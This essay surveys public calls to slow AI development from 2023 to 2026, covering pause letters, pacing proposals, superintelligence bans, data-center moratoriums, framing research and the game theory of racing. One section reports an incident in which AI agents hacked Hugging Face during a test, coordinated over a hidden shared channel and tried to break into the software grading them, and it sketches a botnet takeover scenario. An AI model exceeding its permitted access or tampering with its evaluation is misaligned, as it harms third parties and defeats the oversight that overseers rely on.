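# Public Arguments for Slowing AI Development, and How the Framing of AI Risk Affects Public Opinion

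## What it means to slow AI, and what a frame is

Slowing artificial intelligence means holding back the development of more capable AI systems. Since 2023, scientists, politicians, religious leaders, celebrities and company heads have publicly called on companies or governments to do this. Most of them fear that people will lose control of AI, that criminals or hostile states will misuse it, or that it will disrupt economies faster than societies can adapt. Their opponents say that slowing down is unnecessary, dangerous or impossible. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about whether AI should be described to the public mainly as a threat to human survival, a race with China, a danger to jobs, or a source of too much power for a handful of companies.

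The best-known early call to slow AI was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the labs' work was "still charging ahead", although the letter had helped to make deep fears about AI respectable.

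In September 2026 the head of a frontier company, one of the few firms that build the most capable models, made a related demand. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, replied "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told employees that the company was considering slowing down.

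Amodei thought the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". So both the technology and the request changed between 2023 and 2026.

### What people are asking for

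A pause halts training above some level of capability for a limited time. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, during which labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. If the labs would not stop voluntarily, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. The letter set a minimum length but no explicit condition for resuming training, which seems a real gap. After six months, a lab could have argued that it had waited long enough while critics argued that the protocols were not ready.

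*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a conditional pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain research, and other developers, once notified, would pause related work too. They would resume when their safety precautions reached a set threshold.

Pacing, by contrast, does not require halting anything. Amodei defines it as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models (roughly, to make sure the models do what people intend and resist misuse), with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He adds that training continues. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also holds that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Pacing has no end date and lasts as long as capabilities threaten to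 advance faster than safety work. The industry has no agreed measure of either, so two companies could both sincerely claim to be pacing while moving at very different speeds.

People can also ask for the means to slow AI development without asking anyone to slow down yet. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a count of 1,324 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) stressed that the letter was "not a call to change the pace of development now". Yet a writer in Deseret News (2026) described it as a "very simple" request to slow down until humans can ensure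 control. That is close to a conditional pause, which the employees did not ask for. The reporter for Fortune (2026) had found the letter "notably careful and slightly vague", which may explain the misreading.

A prohibition applies to a kind of AI that nobody had built, at least when campaigners first called for the ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban would have no time limit and would not cover current products. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories wanted controllable tools for particular problems "rather than slowing down AI development". One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart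 Russell, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bloomberg still called it a ban in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

How much a prohibition on superintelligence would stop depends on how the term is defined. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the text that accompanied the statement, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could meet Hardin's definition well before it met the second.

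Some politicians want stricter limits. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want to pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their proposal therefore combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. British legislators also have a bill against superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

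A delay to a set date is the most modest of these measures, and a company can adopt it alone. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Both delays end after a set time. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported these details but opened by describing the decision as holding off a *release*. Delaying training postpones the model itself, whereas a company that delays only the release can still use the finished model internally.

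Local moratoriums on data centers, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI, stop construction but not AI research. On August 18, 2026, commissioners in Jackson County, North Carolina, voted to issue no zoning, building or demolition permits for data centers and to rezone no land for them for one year (Perri 2026, *Jackson implements data center moratorium*). Officials usually want the time to write rules, which was the stated purpose of a one-year halt in Palm Beach County, Florida (Dorsainvil 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). Leon County, also in Florida, halted large projects for 18 months (Harter 2026, *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*). The most consequential vote was probably for a 12-month halt in Loudoun County, Virginia, the country's data center capital (Cornfield 2026, *Virginia's Loudoun County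 Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Even there, the effect on AI is likely to be small as long as developers can apply for permits somewhere else.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national version of this local measure. The bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the moratorium. Its sponsors present it as a way to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A voter who tells a pollster that she favors "a moratorium" could mean either the local or the national version.

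### The main public calls, 2023–2026

- March 22, 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its letter for a six-month pause.
- May 30, 2023: scientists and company heads sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which contains no request to slow down.
- October 22, 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases its call for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- March 2026: Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announce a national data center moratorium bill.
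- June 4, 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, the first frontier company to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- July 28, 2026: employees of frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei publishes the first pacing essay, and Altman and Musk respond favorably.
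- September 23, 2026: Sanders unveils the bill for a permanent ban, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act.
- September 24, 2026: Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination.
- November 18, 2026: the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, pleads with frontier developers to stop.
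- November 30, 2026: Amodei's second essay proposes legal speed limits, and Altman calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

### What a frame is

Amodei has objected to the style of earlier warnings as well as their remedy. In a January 2026 essay, he criticized AI "doomerism", a mostly hostile term for warnings of catastrophe, for using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Communication researchers would call this a complaint about framing.

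Framing researchers most often start from Robert Entman's 1993 definition, quoted in full on a Willamette University page, *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent in a text, in order to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those involved and what to do. Entman's example was American news during the cold war. Reporters presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

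A single sentence can do all four jobs. Take the fact that Anthropic put off training its next model until January. Here are three invented ways of reporting it:

1. With AI close to improving itself beyond anyone's control, Anthropic has prudently put off training its next model until January, and its rivals should have to wait too.
2. Anthropic has recklessly put off training its next model until January, giving Chinese rivals weeks to catch up, and Washington should press American companies to keep going.
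3. Because Congress has written no rules, Anthropic, which no voter chose, has put off training its next model until January on its own say-so; Congress should be setting the dates.

| | Loss of control | Race with China | Company power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI may escape human control | The US may lose its lead | A private firm decides how much risk everyone runs |
| Cause | AI that improves itself | A delay the company chose | Missing rules |
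| Moral judgement | Waiting is prudent | Waiting is reckless | Nobody elected the company |
| Remedy | Make every company wait | Keep training | Let Congress decide |

A reader could accept the fact about January in all three sentences and come away with three different policies.

Psychologists first showed the power of wording with a stricter kind of frame, in which only the description changes and the outcomes stay the same. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), people imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both programs save 200 people on average and differ only in risk. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. A second group had the same choice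 described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, so the shift of 50 percentage points came from the description. People tend to avoid a gamble when the outcomes look like gains and to accept it when they look like losses.

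This is equivalence framing. The versions are logically identical, so a consistent person should answer them alike. It turns up in arguments about AI, for instance when one speaker puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another puts the chance of avoiding it at 90%. But most of the debate uses emphasis framing, in which speakers bring up different considerations. An advocate who talks about extinction gives listeners different information from one who talks about electricity bills. Listeners who then reach different conclusions have not necessarily made a mistake, and a researcher can't easily tell whether the frame changed how they weighed what they already knew or gave them new information.

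### Salience, cues and credibility

Changing what people think about AI is also different from making them care about it. In public opinion research, salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. Someone may tell a pollster they favor a pause in AI development and still vote based on rents and wages. A warning can raise salience without changing opinion if the people who hear it already agree, and it can also change opinion without raising salience.

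Few people have time to study whether an AI system could improve itself, so many take a shortcut and rely on elite cues, which are signals from a prominent person or party. Musk's "Dario is right" is a clear example. It contains no argument, so it can persuade readers only through their opinions of Musk and Amodei.

That depends in turn on source credibility, or how knowledgeable and honest the speaker seems about the subject. The heads of AI companies know the technology better than almost anyone, but their large financial stake in it can make them seem less honest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed part of Amodei's argument but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can have the opposite problem. In 2023 the investor Reid Hoffman told Axios that the people who wrote the pause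 letter had damaged their standing with AI developers, whom they needed to persuade.

The public rarely hears just one of these rival messages, and the competition changes how each one affects opinion. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested this on adults and students, using the issues of limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first measured how strong people found various arguments, then gave participants different mixtures of strong and weak frames from one side or both. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it. Strong frames from opposite sides tended to offset each other. A weak frame usually lost to a strong one, and sometimes pushed people toward the opposing side.

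People usually encounter competing messages about AI. On July 24, 2026, four days before the employees' letter, Microsoft led companies in a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison counted 235 signatories. OpenAI later signed Microsoft's letter, and Altman said the company had also helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios. A newspaper reader could easily have read about both letters in the same week. An experiment in which people read a single warning and then answer a question leaves out the competing messages, so it will probably overstate how much the warning would change their opinions in ordinary life.

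## The case made by people who build AI

Of all the company heads, Dario Amodei has published the most detailed plans for slowing AI, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and he writes that his father died of an illness only a few years before a cure arrived. He still wants to slow AI down because he thinks safety work is no longer keeping up with it.

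### Amodei's argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing, and a further reason to think that it would now help. His reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. AI has begun to speed up AI research, so models have improved drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026.
2. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident showed that a large group of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can act together in harmful ways that nobody asked for.
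3. Within 6–12 months, a more capable group that was just as badly aligned could do catastrophic damage.
4. Researchers can learn a great deal about safety from today's models, so they would make good use of extra time.
5. Gaining a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would therefore greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei has decent evidence that AI is speeding up research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports a November finding by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for safety, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model the same month. If the doubled speed stayed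 constant, companies would make two years of progress in each calendar year, which isn't a runaway process. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each better model speeds up work on the next one. He concedes that AI can't yet build its own successor without people.

The claim about groups of agents rests mainly on one incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The hack happened during a cybersecurity test. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models had also had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months of training, and OpenAI noticed this only after the attack. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the software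 that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks every company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because others, including Anthropic, have had similar but milder ones.

Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". A security engineer might have written that the agents shared information and broke rules to get a better score. Both descriptions could fit the same logs, but Amodei's suggests loyalty and zeal. A reader who pictures a cult will probably want stronger measures than one who pictures a badly designed test.

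The 6–12 month claim is the most speculative of the five, and Amodei presents it as a worry. He imagines agents using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This scenario assumes that capabilities rise while alignment stays as poor as it was in the incident. That looks pessimistic, because OpenAI had strong reasons to fix what went wrong. Amodei could reply that faster research leaves less time for fixes. His window runs from March to September 2027, so people will soon be able to compare the claim with what models can do.

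A botnet of any size is also much less harmful than human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. But someone who finds extinction far-fetched could still accept all five claims in Amodei's argument for pacing.

His reason for thinking that time has become useful is more persuasive. He compares studying the weak models of 2023 for signs of dangerous behavior to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The 2026 models do cheat and deceive, which gives researchers real examples to work on. The argument uncomfortably implies that a pause becomes worthwhile only once the models are dangerous enough to be worth studying.

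### Three steps and five rules

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Nolan reports that its evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI has made the same commitment, according to ABC News, which describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with something in everyone's interest, such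 as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a federal law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of it, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarizes the rest. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it would have five parts:

1. Risk assessments: a company would assess the risks every time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
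2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
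5. Pacing the frontier: a company could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The speed limit is the newest idea in the outline, and Parekh thinks Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to propose one. Normally, a company can use a new model to help develop its successor the day training ends, and the successor can then do the same for the model after that. The speed limit adds a waiting period before each new model can be used this way. In Anthropic's own 14-day version, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, which gives safety researchers a head start with the best available tool.

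Amodei chose a waiting period because he doesn't think the law can simply forbid self-improvement. AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make their chips run more efficiently, and nobody finds that alarming. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period would let lawmakers regulate the whole range without deciding exactly where ordinary automation becomes dangerous. They would still have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements.

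### What the time would buy

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than he thinks democracies can safely slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he accepted in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In November, according to Parekh, he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. To get the extra time, he needs Chinese cooperation or export controls on chips that widen the lead, and he asks for both. If neither works, the fifth claim in his argument is much weaker.

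His particular measures would also delay AI progress by less time than they last. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used one of its models for forecasting AI progress to estimate how long each measure would postpone two milestones. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
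| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait after every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement of its next training run by at least six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The delay is so small mainly because research continues in the meantime, and the eventual training run benefits from the better methods engineers find. The waiting period causes a longer delay because it recurs with each model. But even the 60–90 day version gains only months, while Amodei's argument requires a year or more.

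The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei is offering almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September essay to be suggesting 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver needs to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total.

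The critics also doubt that a year or two of safety research would be enough. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei replies in effect that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. That seems fair, but nobody else knows how long alignment will take either. The case for pacing depends only on the weaker claim that some extra time is better than none, which Lifland accepts. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and good practice for longer ones.

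### How outsiders would check

A company's promise to slow down is worth little if rivals can't tell whether the company is keeping it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying pacing commitments and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks.

Karpf thinks the comparison with bank supervisors fails. Supervisors have power because the law requires their presence and backs it with large fines, while a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. By his account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic.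 He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a real check on it.

Amodei's own plan answers the part of this objection about legal force, but not the parts about pay and revolving doors. In September he called on governments to make other frontier companies admit evaluators, and his November outline would put that requirement into federal law and also let the government block models. METR's published finding about the speed of Anthropic's research modestly supports the evaluators' case, because it gave outsiders a figure they would otherwise have had to take from the company.

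Even an honest evaluator with full access would have trouble certifying that a company was "pacing", because the word has no agreed measure. She could much more easily check whether the company had kept a model away from research for 14 days. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks this vagueness also distorts the politics, since opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. The waiting period is attractive partly because it gives inspectors a date and a list of permitted uses.

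None of this applies to Chinese companies. Amodei wants governments to take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps governments exchange information after an incident, but it can't show whether a distant data center is complying with a limit on the pace of AI development.

### What changed after January

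In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He still saw a limited role for government, and Lawfare quotes his advice to "intervene as surgically as possible".

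In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026, Amodei wanted considerably more. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing of their potential for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Amodei added that models might soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, which could call for harsher measures, but said "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." Three months later, he asked the industry to slow down.

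He attributed the change to the acceleration since the summer and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. These are good reasons to want a slowdown more, but they don't make one easier to achieve, and his objection in January had been that it couldn't be done. If the recipe for powerful AI was simple in January, it was still simple in September. Nor had the hacking of a website by an American company's agents made the Chinese government noticeably more likely to stop.

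The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei also lowered his demand. A slowdown that stays within the American lead doesn't require China's agreement. He still rejects stopping, wants to keep advanced chips away from China, and believes that people can build AI safely. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His September hope for a year or two conflicts most with his January position, since it probably does need the kind of agreement he had called unenforceable.

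### The employees and the rival companies

Amodei took his title from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by staff in his own industry that asked Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the signatories came from every US frontier company, and the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* lists Amodei, executives at Meta and researchers at OpenAI among the signatories.

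The statement argues that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, and that they won't have that option unless someone first works out how to measure and verify a slowdown. Even someone content with AI's current speed could sign that, which helps to explain the number of signatures. Anthropic employees also risked little by signing, since their chief executive signed too and the company publicly praised the statement. Jacob Coxon gave up more for his opinion when he publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly."

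Amodei's first essay appeared days later, on a Saturday, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz quotes all three. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, said "Dario is right", which was a surprise because he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's own calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, was the most guarded. He said "the direction is correct", but added, "The details need working through."

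Altman later said he expects progress to remain rapid but thinks it should be "slower than it otherwise could be", since monitoring models and preparing evidence that they are safe take a lot of resources. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had promised that OpenAI would push for international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". The company also said it would work with other frontier companies whether or not governments helped.

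Their endorsements are more complete than their explanations of why they don't slow down alone. Amodei has given the fullest explanation. He argues that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited alone could quickly lose its place, and that if all of them waited too long, China would pass them. Altman admits that safety measures slow a company down, and OpenAI wants common tests and shared measures of progress toward self-improvement. But he has also said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which sounds like a reason to slow down regardless of what other companies do. Musk and Hassabis gave no reason in their posts, though their companies face the same competition, so they may well share Amodei's reasoning.

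### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. The scores below are invented, with A's first. They combine profit with the value of avoiding a disaster that would hurt both companies.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
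| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 for pacing and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for pacing and 2 for racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by pacing together. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or indifferent to safety. A's chief executive could sincerely want a slower industry and still lose by slowing down first.

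Now let the government charge any company that races a penalty worth 2 points.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Under the rule, pacing is the better choice whatever the other company does, so both pace and each gets 3. This is why a chief executive might ask to be regulated. The rule takes away A's chance of getting 4 but protects it from getting 1. It depends on inspection, however. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that race, the expected penalty falls to 1 point, and a company averages the same number of points whether it races or paces.

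Verification can help even without a law if the companies choose again every month and have set no end date. Suppose each agrees to pace until it learns that the other is racing, and then to race as well. Over six months, honest pacing earns a company 18 points, while cheating without being detected earns 24. If evaluators expose the cheating after one month, the company gets 4 points for that month and 2 for each of the other five, or 14. In this example, evaluators have to catch cheating in less than three months for honest pacing to earn more. A known end date would undermine the arrangement, because nobody can retaliate against a company that cheats in the final month.

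The real situation is harder than the example because there are more than two companies, and a US rule doesn't bind the ones in China. The companies may also value the outcomes differently. A company in the lead has more to gain from a rule that holds everyone to the same speed, while one that is behind may think racing is its only way to catch up.

Amodei also believes that a company can improve its own payoff from acting first, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. In the terms of the example, good publicity and better recruits raise the score for pacing alone above 1. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that when Anthropic tries to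 stay in front so that others will copy it, it also pushes everyone toward superintelligence faster. Amodei admits the tension and concedes that a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully.

### Hype, marketing and rules that shut out rivals

Many people suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing AI development on their own. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they refused, people would know their talk of pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape regulation for their own benefit. Parekh recalls that Washington called the plan a hoax after the rival chief executives had endorsed it.

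Critics say these warnings double as marketing. When the head of a company warns that its product could soon overwhelm human institutions, he also tells investors and customers that it is extraordinarily powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement" for this reason. Berkowitz adds a political motive, arguing that with midterm elections approaching and some legislators demanding action, publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

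Karpf's version of the charge is stronger because it doesn't depend on Amodei lying. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Amodei wants the government to require the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so rivals would bear most of the cost of adapting. In Karpf's view, every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise any of them once they become inconvenient. He would prefer existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to hold companies liable for the harm their products do. His sharpest point is that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

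Amodei mentions that people have accused him of hype, doomerism and regulatory capture. Anthropic's supporters can point out that the rules he wants are aimed at the largest companies. Some earlier bills exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, although Lawfare notes that startups doubt such exemptions spare them the burden. The November outline is better evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. In it, Amodei asks for federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want one lenient federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for anyone who complies with it.

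The companies have also made sacrifices. Besides postponing its next training run, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Constantin reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others in November, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Those people are scarce and expensive, so moving them may cost more than the delay. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

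Anthropic did go public in November. The Straits Times reports that its shares had a record-breaking debut, then fell below their initial price of $83. They were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't see the announcement as a disaster for the company. By Karpf's test, Altman made the bigger sacrifice, although Karpf trusts him far less than Amodei.

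The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain people like Coxon. He resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which doesn't help it sell anything, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working there. Some of the people closest to the technology are clearly frightened of it. Their fear doesn't make Anthropic's preferred rules the right ones, and Coxon's complaint was that the company behaved worse than its warnings implied.

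Anthropic has therefore partly met Sacks's dare. It started pacing before any law required it to, but its waiting period is 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require one four to six times as long. He calls the 14-day period an experiment and says it may get longer.

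## The case made by scientists, campaigners, religious leaders and politicians

Since 2023, people outside the AI companies have asked for much more than a 14-day wait. Most of them don't own an AI company, so it is hard to accuse them of advertising one. They also have no training runs to postpone, so they can slow AI only by persuading companies or governments to do it.

### Two appeals in 2023

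The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 pause letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. No major lab paused, and Musk had incorporated his own AI company the same month the letter was published. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the leading company could have agreed to at least part of the pause without changing its plans.

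In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, signed it weeks after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis also signed. Signing did not commit the company heads to any action.

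Governments did act in the following months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. ChatGPT's popularity had already pushed AI up the agenda, so the earlier signatories probably deserve only part of the credit. Neither measure slowed development, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

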